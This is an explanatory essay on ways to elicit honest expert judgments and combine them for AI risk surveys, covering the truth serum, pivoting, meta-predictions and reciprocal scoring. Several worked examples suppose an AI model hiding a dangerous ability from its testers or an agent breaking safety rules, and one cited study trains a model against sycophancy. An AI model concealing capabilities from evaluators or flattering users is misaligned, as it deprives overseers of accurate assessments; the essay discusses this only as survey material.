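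They think that expertise may matter more in forecasting than in answering factual questions, because experts know more about both the subject and what other people believe about it. The poor result for self-rated experts on the elections fits this explanation, but it is weak evidence. Only 32 people rated themselves that highly, and each predicted 25 of the 110 races, so they made about seven predictions per race on average.

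Chance is probably another reason for the smaller gains. Even someone with all the evidence can't be sure who will win a football game, so a better way of combining opinions can remove only some of the errors. The most accurate forecast of the 2018 games, the majority vote of media commentators, was right only 65% of the time.

Questions about AI risk include both kinds. The question of whether a model is hiding an ability from its testers already has an answer, and a few people may have good evidence about it that others lack. Whether governments will react in time to a warning depends partly on events that haven't happened, so answering that question is more like predicting a football game. On this evidence, the method is more promising for questions about existing AI systems than for questions about the next thirty years.

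Organisers would also need a way to find the experts. They could test people with seed questions, as Rutchick and colleagues did with their quizzes, but that would weaken the method's main attraction, which is that it works without a track record.

### Giving more weight to the better informed

The original method doesn't always give more weight to people with better evidence. Suppose someone in the Philadelphia model has no private signal. She keeps the prior of 7/12, so she votes yes, and she expects 5/6 of the others to do the same. She contributes 1 − 5/6 = 1/6 towards yes, more than the 1/7 from a yes voter with some evidence.

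*Hidden Experts in the Crowd* (Wilkening, Martinie and Howe, 2022) corrects this with a version of the method based on confidence. Under its "surprisingly confident" rule, each respondent gives a probability and predicts the average probability that others will give. The organisers choose the answer in which the group is more confident than it predicted. In the Philadelphia model, respondents give "yes" an average probability of 50% but predict an average of 57%, so the rule correctly chooses "no". The person without a private signal gives a probability of 7/12 and expects the others to average 7/12, so she contributes nothing to the difference between the two averages.

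The new rule outperformed the original on a set of 500 problems. People who were right more often on similar problems also had more influence on the group's decision, as the theory predicts. *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd* (Martinie, Wilkening and Howe, 2020) uses the same gap between a person's probability and her prediction of the average to weight probability forecasts. It tests the method on 500 true-or-false statements from school science, which may make these methods look better than they are for the same reason that questions about state capitals do.

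McCoy and Prelec address small and noisy panels with a statistical model. They treat each prediction as an imperfect version of the ideal calculation, and estimate the prior and signal rates that best explain all the votes and predictions together. The model gives each answer a probability, so an analyst can see how close the leading answers are. If the same people answer several questions, it can also estimate each person's expertise without knowing any of the right answers. The model performed well compared with other statistical models on data from seven studies, which included art prices and skin lesions but no forecasts of future events.

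## How can honest answers be rewarded when no outcome can be checked?

The surprisingly popular method assumes that respondents vote for the answer they believe. Someone who works for an AI company may have reasons to vote differently, and a Brier score gives her little incentive to answer honestly about extinction or the year 2100. In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum, a payment rule that doesn't need an outcome. It uses each respondent's own answer and meta-prediction, so organisers can pay people as soon as everyone has replied.

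### How the truth serum scores an answer

Each respondent picks one of several answers and predicts what share of respondents will pick each one. Her score has two parts. The information score rewards an answer for being more common than people predicted:

information score = ln(actual share of her answer / geometric mean of its predicted shares).

*A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards* (Carvalho and Larson, 2011) gives the example of an answer that 50% of people choose. The answer scores ln 2, or +0.69, if people's predictions of that share averaged 25%, and −0.41 if they averaged 75%.

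The prediction score penalises inaccurate meta-predictions. If x is the actual share of each answer and y is the share she predicted, it is

prediction score = Σ x ln(y/x),

where the sum runs over all the possible answers. It is zero if she predicted every share exactly and negative otherwise.

In the Philadelphia model, where two-thirds of respondents wrongly say yes, the scores are:

| | Yes | No |
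|---|---|---|
| Actual share | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Geometric mean of predicted shares | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Information score | −0.19 | +0.62 |
| Prediction score of the people who gave this answer | −0.11 | −0.01 |

Each yes voter loses about 0.305 points in total and each no voter gains about 0.61. There are twice as many yes voters, so the gains and losses cancel. This always happens when the two parts have equal weight. (Organisers can add a fixed fee so that nobody ends up owing money.)

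### Why honesty pays

The yes voters lost points, but they couldn't have known this in advance. The scoring gave them a reason to lie only if they expected lying to earn more points.

*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) explains the incentive with a question about whether people have ever exaggerated their tax deductions. People who have exaggerated tend to give higher estimates of how common it is than people who haven't. Suppose a woman who has exaggerated guesses that 60% of people have, and expects those who haven't to guess 40%. She then expects the average prediction to be below 60%, so she thinks "yes" will be more common than predicted. Someone who has never exaggerated expects the same of "no", for the same reason. This holds even for people who think they are in the minority.

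In the Philadelphia model, the expected information scores are:

| | If she says yes | If she says no |
|---|---|---|
| She believes the answer is yes | +0.01 | −0.55 |
| She believes the answer is no | −0.14 | +0.32 |

The logarithm makes this work in general, because it turns the information score into a measure of how much an answer would help the other respondents. A yes voter gives a probability of 1/3 that Philadelphia isn't the capital. If she heard another respondent say no, she would raise it to 7/9, which increases its logarithm by ln(7/3), or 0.85. A no voter would raise her probability from 5/6 to 35/36, a gain of 0.15 in the logarithm. With two yes voters for every no voter, the average gain is 0.62, which equals the information score for "no".

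A respondent's answer is in effect evidence that everyone else learns from, and her score depends on how much probability they then give to the truth. The logarithmic score is a proper scoring rule, so on average she does best by giving them the evidence she really has. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) generalises this idea. It shows that organisers can pay people for how much their answers reveal about other people's answers, and that distorting an answer can't make it reveal more.

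### When honesty is not the only stable outcome

Prelec proved that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that it is each respondent's best choice if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes a common prior, conditional independence and a very large panel. Weaver and Prelec are sceptical that real surveys meet these conditions. A common prior, for instance, implies that everyone who gives the same answer makes the same prediction, but their predictions vary a lot.

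Carvalho and Larson consider the need for a large panel by far the most demanding condition. In a panel of ten, a respondent's own answer adds ten percentage points to that answer's share. If nobody else gives it and the predictions for it averaged 5%, she scores +0.69 solely because she counts toward the share. This may matter less in practice, since Weaver and Prelec found that average scores changed little as one of their samples grew from 10 people to about 36.

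A more basic problem is that honesty isn't the only equilibrium. Suppose everyone ignores the question, tosses a coin to choose an answer, and predicts a 50–50 split. Both answers are then as common as predicted, so everyone scores zero, and in a large panel nobody can do better by thinking about the question. Honest respondents also average zero when the two parts of the score have equal weight, so as a group they have no financial reason to prefer honesty. Halving the weight of the prediction score helps a little. In the Philadelphia model, honest respondents would then score about 0.03 points on average, while coin-tossers would still score zero.

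Respondents could also all reverse their answers, saying no when they believe yes and yes when they believe no. If they reversed their predictions too, they would score exactly as they would for honesty. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that no rule can score honesty higher than this reversal unless the organiser knows the prior. This is mostly a theoretical worry, because respondents would have to agree to do it in advance. They are much more likely to share a habit of giving a bland answer.

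### Other ways to pay for honesty

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) reviews more than 25 methods for rewarding honest answers when no outcome can be checked. The main ones differ in what respondents must do and what else the method requires.

| Method | What each respondent gives | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian truth serum | An answer and a prediction of everyone's answers | A large panel |
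| Peer prediction | An answer | An organiser who knows the prior and how common each answer would be in each case |
| Robust truth serum | A yes or no and a prediction of the yes share | Three or more people and a yes-or-no question |
| Choice-matching | An answer and a reply to a second question | A checkable second question that people with different beliefs answer differently |
| Bayesian market | A decision to buy or sell | A yes-or-no question and a suitable price |

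In peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, the organiser turns each answer into a forecast of another respondent's answer. In the Philadelphia model, a yes counts as a forecast that a randomly chosen colleague has an 86% chance of saying yes, and a no counts as a forecast of 71%. If the others answer honestly, someone who believes yes expects a Brier penalty of 0.122 for saying yes and 0.143 for saying no. But if everyone says yes whatever they believe, each person's penalty is 0.020, which is lower than they would expect if everyone answered honestly.

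Gao and colleagues saw something similar when online workers played a simple version of this game over many rounds. Lehmann reports that the players soon settled on untruthful answers that paid more, while a group on a fixed fee answered more honestly. People who take a survey only once have less chance to learn that untruthful answers pay more. But for AI risk the method fails at an earlier step, because nobody knows the prior or the signal rates.

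Jens Witkowski and David Parkes designed the robust truth serum for small panels. The organiser takes one colleague's prediction of the share of people who will answer yes, raises it if the respondent says yes, lowers it by the same amount if she says no, and scores the result against a third person's answer. A prediction of 71% would become 100% or 43%. A respondent with evidence for yes thinks the best estimate is higher than the colleague's prediction, so she wants that prediction raised. As in the original serum, respondents also earn a score for their own predictions.

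Choice-matching asks each respondent two questions. It pays her partly for her own reply to the second and partly for the replies to it from people who gave the same answer as her to the first. She therefore wants to be grouped with people whose replies she trusts, usually those who share her beliefs. An organiser could ask first about extinction and then about next year's benchmark scores. But Epoch AI's scoring of 2025 forecasts suggests that people who disagree about the long run can be equally accurate about the near term. If they also make similar near-term forecasts, a respondent loses nothing by answering the extinction question dishonestly.

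Finding a suitable second question has proved hard elsewhere too. Lehmann describes a study in Warsaw that paired a question about paying for solar panels with one about donating to reforestation. Only 54% of respondents thought willingness to pay for one went with willingness to pay for the other, and 25% thought the reverse.

Bayesian markets, which Aurélien Baillon proposed in 2017, are easier to explain. An asset pays one cent for each percentage point of respondents who buy it, and buying counts as answering yes. At a price of 83 cents in the Philadelphia model, voters who think the answer is yes would buy, because they expect a payout of 86 cents, and those who think it is no would sell, because they expect 71 cents. The actual payout would be 67 cents, so the sellers would profit. To learn someone's probability of an AI crisis, the organiser could ask whether it is above 1%, then above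 2%, and so on, but Lehmann points out that a hundred such questions would exhaust respondents.

### What happened when researchers paid psychologists to confess

Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec used the truth serum to ask psychologists whether they had used questionable practices in their own research. They emailed 5,964 academics at major US universities, and 2,155 replied. The survey listed ten such practices in random order. For each one, respondents said whether they had used it, then estimated what percentage of other psychologists had and what percentage of those would admit it.

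Because the survey was anonymous, the researchers couldn't pay people according to their scores, so they gave money to charities the respondents chose. They told one group that the size of the donation would depend on how truthful their answers were, according to a scoring method published in the journal *Science*. They told a control group only that they would make a donation. The table shows the admission rates in each group for five of the practices.

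| Practice | Control group | Truth serum group |
|---|---|---|
| Not reporting everything a study measured | 63.4% | 66.5% |
| Not reporting all of a study's conditions | 27.7% | 27.4% |
| Presenting an unexpected finding as predicted | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Stopping data collection early after getting the desired result | 15.6% | 22.5% |
| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% |

The increases for unexpected findings and stopping early are unlikely to be due to chance, even allowing for the ten practices tested. Admissions of falsifying data almost tripled, but so few people admitted it that chance could explain the difference. The serum tended to have more effect on practices that respondents found harder to defend, as you would expect if it discourages false denials, but this pattern is much weaker without the falsification result.

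The question about who would admit a practice can also be used to estimate how common the practice is. If 35% of psychologists admit to something and their colleagues think only half of those who did it would say so, the true figure could be 70%. The researchers took the geometric mean of the admission rate, the respondents' direct estimates and this adjusted figure. For falsifying data, the mean was 9%, while only 1.7% admitted doing it. The 9% depends heavily on psychologists' suspicions about each other, which may be too cynical. An AI survey could similarly ask what share of colleagues who privately put the risk above 10% would say so on a questionnaire.

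### Tests in which researchers could catch false claims

More admissions don't prove more honesty, because nobody knows how many psychologists really did these things. Weaver and Prelec used a test that could detect false claims. They asked people which names, brands and terms they recognised, and a third of the items were invented. In one experiment, 117 students took the test online under four payment schemes. After each item, students in the truth serum groups saw how much they had earned.

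| Payment | Invented items "recognised" | Real items recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed amount per item | 24% | 58% |
| Fixed amount, plus 25 cents for each item recognised | 55% | 77% |
| Truth serum | 13% | 54% |
| Truth serum, plus 25 cents for each item recognised | 16% | 56% |

The serum almost cancelled out the bribe's effect. In another experiment, with a smaller bribe, people who had signed an oath to tell the truth claimed to know 52% of the invented items, compared with 21% for those in the serum group.

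Weaver and Prelec also found a case in which lying would have scored better than honesty. When they calculated scores for people who had received only the bribe, claiming to know an invented item scored +0.23 on average, while denying it scored +0.08. These people exaggerated a lot but seem to have underestimated how much others would, so false claims were more common than predicted. Under the serum, honesty scores best only if most other people are honest too.

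Results on donations are less consistent. Weaver and Prelec asked people to vote on giving $4 each to a US arts agency. When the vote was real, 44% were in favour, compared with 76% when it was hypothetical and 47% when it was hypothetical but the serum applied. In a similar study of students by Barrage and Lee, 40% voted to donate real money and 81% hypothetical money. Lehmann reports that the serum lowered the 81% only to 66%, and that it worked only on women and on people with little experience of such studies. If that holds more widely, the serum could work less well on a panel of senior AI researchers, most of whom are men.

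### Do people respond to the rule or to the promise?

Almost no participants in these experiments knew how the scoring worked. Weaver and Prelec told participants that an MIT professor had recently invented it and that people who tell the truth score higher overall. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and argues that most tests of the truth serum have tested this promise rather than the scoring. Organisers could make the same promise and pay people at random. He also considers the promise potentially deceptive, because it is true only if the other respondents are honest and all the assumptions hold.

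Frank and colleagues found some support for this criticism. They asked people to report coin flips and dice rolls and paid more for heads and high numbers. Telling people that an algorithm could detect truthful answers reduced exaggeration, but also showing them their scores made little further difference.

There is also some evidence that the payments themselves matter. In one of Weaver and Prelec's experiments, 27 people got no explanation and were not asked to be honest. They saw only what they earned after each item, based on scores from an earlier group. They claimed to know fewer invented items as the test went on, and by the last quarter they were claiming fewer than people on a fixed payment had. But they got immediate feedback on 60 items, whereas a survey of AI researchers might ask each person only a few questions and pay them weeks later.

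Baillon, Peker and van der Zee instead explained everything to participants when they tested peer betting, a close relative of the Bayesian market, and gave no hint that honesty was the best strategy. People had to work out which of two boxes was the right one, and could do extra unpaid work to draw a marble from it as a clue. According to Lehmann, those betting on which box was right did the most extra work, those betting on each other's answers did less, and those on a fixed payment did the least. This is better evidence than most of the truth serum experiments provide, because nobody had to trust the organisers' word. In a separate study, however, a Bayesian market made no difference to how truthful people were.

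Understanding and trust matter less when the respondent is a language model, because training pushes it towards whatever scores well. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) used the truth serum to train a model not to give in to users who disagreed with it. On true-or-false questions, the model changed its answer under pressure 4% of the time, down from 23%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Training with robust truth serum scores didn't have this effect, although honesty is an equilibrium under those scores too. Mytsyk and colleagues suspect that the extra reward for rarer answers caused the improvement.

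The results for people remain mixed. In *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, Schoenegger and Verheyen failed to replicate an earlier finding that the serum changed how people answered questions on rating scales. Lehmann concludes that the evidence for payment rules like these is too sparse and weak to recommend using them in science or policy yet. That seems right to me for the main results of an AI survey, but it isn't a reason to avoid running a trial. AI Impacts already assigns respondents to different question wordings at random, and it could do the same with payment.

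### What payment could change in an AI risk survey

Experts may shade their answers even without outside pressure. Carvalho, Dimitrov and Larson (2013), in *Inducing Honest Reporting Without Observing Outcomes*, describe how experts with a reputation to protect tend to stay close to the expected consensus, while those still building one may exaggerate whatever they think the consensus will understate. An established AI researcher might therefore report 5% when she believes 20%, and a newcomer might report a higher figure than he believes. Payment for honesty could counter both habits, as well as answers meant to please an employer or alarm the public.

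The payments would have to be large, though. In the earlier example, experts start at 5% and each tests a model for a hidden dangerous ability. An expert with a positive result should say the probability is above 10%. If she hides this, she gives up about 0.28 points of expected information score, which is less than $3 at $10 a point. To make the lie cost her $1,000, the organisers would have to pay about $3,600 a point. Even that may not be enough for someone who thinks she could lose her job for answering honestly.

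Anonymity would protect an expert better, but it makes payment harder because organisers need to know whom to pay. Donating the money to charity avoids this problem but weakens the incentive. Weaver and Prelec suggest that for stigmatised behaviour, anonymity may encourage honesty more than even large payments do.

The serum also does little to stop people from hiding their views when everyone expects them to. Suppose all the worried researchers in a large panel say "below 10%", and everyone expects this. The panel's predictions already account for those answers, so a worried researcher loses no money by giving the same one. Payment works better when some people are hiding their views and others don't expect them to.

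The serum could also make respondents more careful. In Weaver and Prelec's first experiment, people scored with it spent 7 minutes 23 seconds on the questionnaire, compared with 6 minutes 28 seconds for everyone else. An AI researcher who takes a little longer may notice that a question asks about permanent disempowerment as well as extinction.

Paying people to answer honestly can't correct their mistakes. Weaver and Prelec's test included the invented term "interjunction", supposedly from the language arts. Even under the truth serum, 54% of people said they recognised it. They probably weren't lying, since it closely resembles "interjection". Similarly, if a faulty safety test has misled most of a panel, the serum can only encourage the experts to report their mistaken beliefs.

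## How can meta-predictions correct an average of probabilities?

A simple average counts shared information once for each expert, even when every expert answers honestly. In *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information is Shared*, Palley and Soll (2019) proposed also asking each respondent to predict the group's average answer, then using these predictions to correct the average. They call this method pivoting. Palley first developed it in his dissertation, *Eliciting and Aggregating Forecasts When Information is Shared* (2016).

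### Why predictions lean further towards the shared evidence

Suppose a large panel is estimating how often an AI agent breaks a safety rule during a long task. The true rate is 18%. Every expert has read the same report of 50 test runs, in which the agent happened to break the rule in only three of them (6%). Each expert has also done 50 runs of her own and weights the two sets equally because they are the same size.

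An expert who saw ten violations in her own runs (20%) answers 13%, halfway between 20% and the report's 6%. Because 13% is her best estimate of the true rate, she expects her colleagues' runs to average 13% too. She expects each colleague to answer halfway between the rate in their own runs and the report's 6%, so she predicts an average answer of 9.5%. An expert who saw eight violations (16%) answers 11% and predicts 8.5%.

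Across the panel, the private runs average 18%, the answers average 12% and the predictions average 9%. The report lowers every answer, and it lowers the predictions further because each expert guesses her colleagues' private results from an estimate that is already too low.

Palley and Soll's model generalises this. Let s be the estimate that the shared evidence alone supports, including the common prior. Let θ be the truth and w the weight that each expert gives to her private signal. In a large panel the private signals average θ, so

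mean own answer: F = (1 − w)s + wθ

mean meta-prediction: G = (1 − w)s + wF.

Subtracting one from the other gives

F − G = w(θ − F).

Since w is positive, the gap between the two averages has the same sign as the error, so if answers are higher than predicted on average, the truth is higher still. Dividing the gap by w gives the full correction, θ = F + (F − G)/w. In the example, this is 12% + 3%/0.5 = 18%.

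### The minimal pivot

Organisers rarely know w, so they can't calculate the full correction. The minimal pivot sets w to 1, its highest possible value, which gives the smallest correction:

2 × mean own answer − mean meta-prediction.

With averages of 12% and 9%, the result is 15%. This removes half of the error in the example, because w is one half.

The same formula helps in the earlier example, where three experts share one positive test and each also has a private negative one. All three say 50%, although their combined evidence supports 6%. Each expects her colleagues to answer 72% on average, because she doesn't know that their private tests were negative too. The minimal pivot gives 2 × 50% − 72% = 28%, which is much better than 50% but still too high.

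Pivoting works less well when only some of the panel have private evidence. If a share p of the experts have it, the minimal pivot removes a fraction pw of the error instead of w. Suppose only one in five experts did their own runs. The answers then average 7.2% and the predictions about 6.1%, so the pivot gives 8.3%, although the true rate is 18%.

In the model, a large panel's minimal pivot never overshoots. In practice, it can overshoot if experts misjudge their colleagues. If the experts in the first example predicted an average of 3% instead of 9%, because they thought their colleagues were complacent, the pivot would give 21%. A small panel's pivot can also overshoot by chance, when the panel's private signals are unusually high or low.

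The pivot can give a result below 0 or above 1. If answers average 3% and predictions average 7%, it gives −1%. Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, replaces such results with the nearest possible probability, here 0%, which is an awkward estimate for a risk that experts put at 3% on average. Pivoting the log odds instead would give about 1.3%, but the derivation above wouldn't justify it.

Some evidence suggests that meta-predictions are less useful for correcting small probabilities. In one of Palley and Soll's experiments, people estimated how often biased coins land heads, using some flips that everyone saw and others that only some people saw. Both their answers and their predictions of other people's answers drifted towards 50%, perhaps because people expect coins to be fair. The minimal pivot helped most with coins close to 50% and less with coins close to 0% or 100%. AI experts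 have no such reason to start from 50%, so the problem may be smaller for them, but results for coins close to 50% may not carry over to a 2% risk.

### A larger correction

Rilling argues that organisers should double the correction, using 3 × mean own answer − 2 × mean meta-prediction, which he calls the neutral pivot. If the mean own answer is 12% and the mean meta-prediction is 9%, this gives 18%.

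Doubling the correction is the most an organiser can do without risking a worse result than the plain average. The neutral pivot, which doubles it, removes a fraction 2pw of the average's error. Since pw can't exceed 1, the pivot at worst turns an underestimate into an overestimate of the same size.

| Value of pw | Error left by the minimal pivot | Error left by the neutral pivot |
|---|---|---|
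| 0.1 | 90% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 50% | None |
| 0.67 | 33% | 33%, in the opposite direction |
| 0.9 | 10% | 80%, in the opposite direction |

Rilling calculates that the neutral pivot has a 94% chance of being closer than the minimal pivot if p and w are equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. That condition on p and w is a convenient assumption, not a finding about real panels. The guarantee also applies only to large crowds, and Rilling found that the neutral pivot did poorly with about five people.

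### Weighting people instead of moving the average

Pivoting moves the average without identifying who knows more. In *Boosting the Wisdom of Crowds Within a Single Judgment Problem*, Palley and Satopää (2023) instead weight each person's answer differently, an approach they called selective averaging in an earlier version. They design the weights so that, if everyone reported perfectly, the weighted average would equal the best estimate from all the evidence combined.

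Meta-predictions can help with this, as in the panel where one in five experts did her own runs. The other four-fifths know only the report, so they answer 6% and expect the average answer to be 6%. Those with private runs answer 12% on average and predict an average of 6.6%. Averaging only the answers of people whose two numbers differ gives 12%, which is closer to the truth than the minimal pivot (8.3%) or the neutral pivot (9.4%). Real respondents are harder to sort, because someone who expects everyone to disagree with her may have rare evidence or may simply believe a bad argument.

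Martinie and colleagues, whose method uses a similar gap, also extremised the weighted result. This was significantly more accurate than all the other methods they tried on 500 true-or-false problems with five levels of difficulty. Extremising is less suitable for a risk of a few percent, because it could push the estimate in the wrong direction.

Rilling compared several methods on twelve existing datasets, each with 46 to 165 respondents. Pivots had smaller errors than the mean on all twelve, as did Palley and Satopää's weights. The table shows how much they reduced the typical error (the root mean squared error) on eight of the datasets.

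| Task | Minimal pivot | Palley and Satopää's weights | Neutral pivot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins, everyone has private flips | 29% | 30% | 30% |
| Coins, some people have private flips | 16% | 21% | 27% |
| Coins, some people all see the same extra flips | 8% | 7% | 8% |
| Grocery prices | 7% | 8% | 13% |
| Calories in photographed food | 5% | 6% | 9% |
| General knowledge, middle level of difficulty | 8% | 12% | 15% |
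| College basketball, last 16 teams | 2% | 3% | 3% |
| College basketball, last 64 teams | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The neutral pivot was the most accurate method on eight of the twelve datasets. This result is less conclusive than it sounds, because five of the twelve are Martinie and colleagues' 500 problems split by difficulty.

Basketball is the only task in which people forecast future events, and the methods barely helped there. Rilling also used the true answers to calculate which multiple of the gap would have minimized the error on each dataset. For the round of 64, even that multiple gave an error only about 1% below the mean's, so no choice of pivot could have helped much. This fits the small gains that Rutchick and colleagues found when they tried the surprisingly popular method on sports and elections.

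Some people all saw the same extra flips of certain coins, and those coins may resemble AI questions more closely than the other coins do. Staff at one company who have seen the same internal test results are like the people who saw the same extra flips. Averaging people's answers can't cancel the luck in evidence they share, and the pivots reduced the error for those coins by only 8%.

Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), however, found in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* that neither the minimal pivot nor the simple mean performed consistently well across 14 datasets of human forecasts. They got better results by scoring forecasters against each other over many questions and averaging only the top scorers' forecasts.

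### Fitting a line to beliefs and predictions

In the Philadelphia model, where the right answer is no, respondents give "yes" an average probability of 50% and predict that the average will be 57%. The minimal pivot lowers the 50% to 43%. This moves the estimate in the right direction, but a large panel's combined evidence is enough to settle the question.

In *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs*, Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai (2026) propose population-mean-based aggregation, a method intended to correct the average using meta-predictions. They work out what the average probability would be if the true answer were yes and what it would be if the true answer were no. They then choose the answer whose expected average is closer to the actual one.

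Nobody has to report those two averages, because organisers can recover them from the meta-predictions. Each respondent's prediction should equal

her probability of yes × the average if yes is true + her probability of no × the average if no is true.

On a graph of predictions against beliefs, this relationship is a straight line. In the Philadelphia model, people who vote no have a belief of 1/6 and predict a group mean of 0.524, while people who vote yes have a belief of 2/3 and predict 0.595. Organisers can draw the line through these two points and extend it to beliefs of 0 and 1, which people would hold if they were certain.

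| | Belief in yes | Predicted group mean |
|---|---|---|
| Someone certain of no | 0 | 0.500 |
| No voters | 1/6 | 0.524 |
| Yes voters | 2/3 | 0.595 |
| Someone certain of yes | 1 | 0.643 |

A person certain that the answer is no would predict exactly the average that occurs when the answer is no, so that average is 0.50. By the same reasoning, the average is 0.643 when the answer is yes. The actual average is 0.50, so the answer is no.

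Using both ends of the line avoids the surprisingly popular method's false alarm in the earlier example. There, experts start with a 5% belief that a model is hiding a dangerous ability, and 24 of 100 get a false positive, so their average belief is 5.2%. The line reaches 4.5% if the model isn't hiding the ability and 14.2% if it is. Since 5.2% is much closer to 4.5%, the organisers would correctly conclude that the model isn't hiding it.

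Small inaccuracies in the predictions can still distort the correction. In this example, experts with a negative result should predict an average of 4.6%, and those with a positive result should predict 6.2%. If they rounded to the nearest 5%, they would all predict 5%, and the line would be flat.

With more respondents, the points won't lie exactly on a line, so organisers fit a line by ordinary regression. If there are three or more possible answers, they fit a plane or its equivalent in more dimensions. Chen and colleagues construct a case with three possible answers in which the most surprisingly popular answer is wrong but their method would still work. They also describe a shorter version for yes-or-no questions, in which most people say only which answer they think is more likely and a few give probabilities and predictions.

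### What the method assumes

Apart from a large panel and a common prior, the basic proof depends on three assumptions:

- Nobody's signal reveals the answer for certain, and given the true answer, each respondent's signal is nearly independent of most other people's. Chen and colleagues warn that this wouldn't hold for a political question if everyone relied on the same few noisy news sources.
- The average belief differs depending on which answer is true.
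- Beliefs vary enough to fix the line. For a yes-or-no question, this means that at least two people have different beliefs.

A report that everyone has read does no harm if they all know the others have read it too, because it then acts as part of the common prior. Hidden overlap is worse, because if several experts' tests use the same faulty prompts and nobody realises it, the average belief can be far from both ends of the line, or close to the wrong end.

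Respondents don't need to understand each other perfectly. Chen and colleagues show that individual mistakes about the group cancel out in a large panel if they are independent of each other and of the respondents' own beliefs. The mistakes can also share a bias, as long as the average errors at the two ends of the line add up to less than the true distance between them. That total must be below 14.3 percentage points in the Philadelphia model and 9.7 in the hidden-ability example.

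Chen and colleagues also give a formula for a panel size that guarantees the right answer with a chosen probability. For 95% in the Philadelphia model, the formula gives a minimum of 9,000 people, which is a very cautious bound. If the organisers somehow knew the line exactly, about 30 people would be enough.

In very small panels, meta-predictions may not be enough to determine the right probability. Suppose two people give an answer probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, and each correctly predicts what the other will say. Chen and colleagues show that their combined evidence might support a probability of 50%, or might rule the answer out completely. Which is right depends on how the two got their evidence, which can't be worked out from their probabilities and predictions. Asking what each thinks the other predicts, and so on for any fixed number of steps, doesn't always solve this.

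### The experiment on NFT prices

Chen and colleagues tested their method on the prices of non-fungible tokens (NFTs), in this case digital artworks with ownership recorded on a blockchain. They recruited 199 participants at the National University of Singapore and showed each one ten of 20 artworks. Participants divided 100% probability among four price ranges, from below 250 Singapore dollars to above 21,500, and then predicted the average probability the group would give each range.

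The participants also took a six-question quiz about NFTs and cryptocurrencies. Before fitting the model, Chen and colleagues used the quiz results to estimate what someone with each participant's knowledge would believe, which reduced the noise in the reported beliefs.

Their method missed the right price range by an average of 1.25 ranges. Choosing the range that participants gave the highest average probability missed by 1.50, and choosing the range with the highest average prediction missed by 1.40. The method's advantage over average probabilities was significant at the 5% level in one test but not in another, and its advantage over average predictions could easily be due to chance. When Chen and colleagues grouped the prices into low and high, their method classified 12 artworks correctly and the surprisingly popular method classified ten correctly.

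These results look worse when compared with simple guesses. Choosing a range at random would miss by 1.2 on average, and always choosing the second-cheapest range would miss by 0.85. The new method chose the right range for five of the 20 artworks, the same as the average for random guessing. It put three of the four most expensive artworks in the cheapest range. The experiment therefore shows at most that the method did somewhat better than other ways of combining these answers. The participants may have known too little about NFT prices for any method to do well.

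### Events that the evidence doesn't settle

Like the surprisingly popular method, population-mean-based aggregation is better suited to questions about existing facts than to questions about future events. Even all the evidence available today may not settle whether a catastrophe will happen by 2050.

Suppose the experts in the hidden-ability example agree that the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 is 20% if the model is hiding the ability and 1% if it isn't, and their only other evidence is their test results. When the organisers ask for the probability of a catastrophe, the average answer will be about 3.7% if the model is hiding the ability and 1.9% if it isn't. A line through the experts' beliefs and predictions reaches 1.8% for "no catastrophe" and 11.4% for "catastrophe". Both averages are closer to 1.8%, so population-mean-based aggregation would produce the answer "no catastrophe"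 in both cases, even when the full evidence supports a 20% risk.

The method fails here because the test results are no longer independent given the answer. Even if we knew a catastrophe was coming, the results would still tend to agree, since they all depend on whether the model is hiding the ability. By adding experts, the organisers would learn more about the model but could never settle what happens in 2050.

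Pivoting suits such a question better because it can estimate any probability instead of choosing between yes and no. If the model is hiding the ability, the minimal pivot correctly raises the average, but only from 3.7% to 5.3%, still far below 20%.

The organisers would do better to ask whether the model is hiding the ability. A large panel could answer that correctly, and if the answer was yes, the organisers could use the experts' figure of 20% for the risk. But meta-predictions can't test that figure. If everyone believes it and expects everyone else to give it, the answers will match the predictions even if the figure is wrong.

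## What happens when forecasters are scored against one another?

Reciprocal scoring pays people only for their meta-predictions, whereas the Bayesian truth serum also pays them for their own answers. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed dividing skilled forecasters into two separate groups and paying each member according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median. Like the truth serum, this method doesn't require knowing the outcome.

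A forecaster who thinks highly of the other group will expect its members to research the question and reach a good answer. She can't see their work, so her best way to predict that answer is to research the question herself.

The method also covers questions whose answers can never be observed. Suppose a government wants to know whether compulsory masks would reduce deaths in a pandemic. Asking forecasters how many people will die if masks become compulsory, and how many if they don't, wouldn't isolate the effect of the rule, because governments are more likely to impose masks when a pandemic is severe. Someone who is sure that masks save lives could still expect more deaths with the rule than without it. Karger and colleagues instead ask what would happen if the rule took effect immediately and everything else stayed the same. Nobody can observe the same pandemic with and without the rule,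 so a Brier score can't be used to judge estimates of the difference.

### Anna, Bob and Charlie

Karger and colleagues give an example of how scoring forecasters against one another could fail. Anna, Bob and Charlie each forecast how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. They can answer 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win a prize only if all three give the same answer.

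If all three do the serious work and say 500 million, nobody can gain by switching, so this is an equilibrium. But the same is true if they all say 100 million, or all say 0. The organisers can't tell which of these has happened, because they don't know the right answer.

To rule out the lazy outcomes, Karger and colleagues assume that Anna always does the serious work and that Bob and Charlie know someone in the group does. They also assume that everyone expects serious work to lead to the same answer. Bob and Charlie can then win only by saying 500 million. (Strictly speaking, both could still be lazy, since neither would gain by switching alone, but they would be certain to win nothing.)

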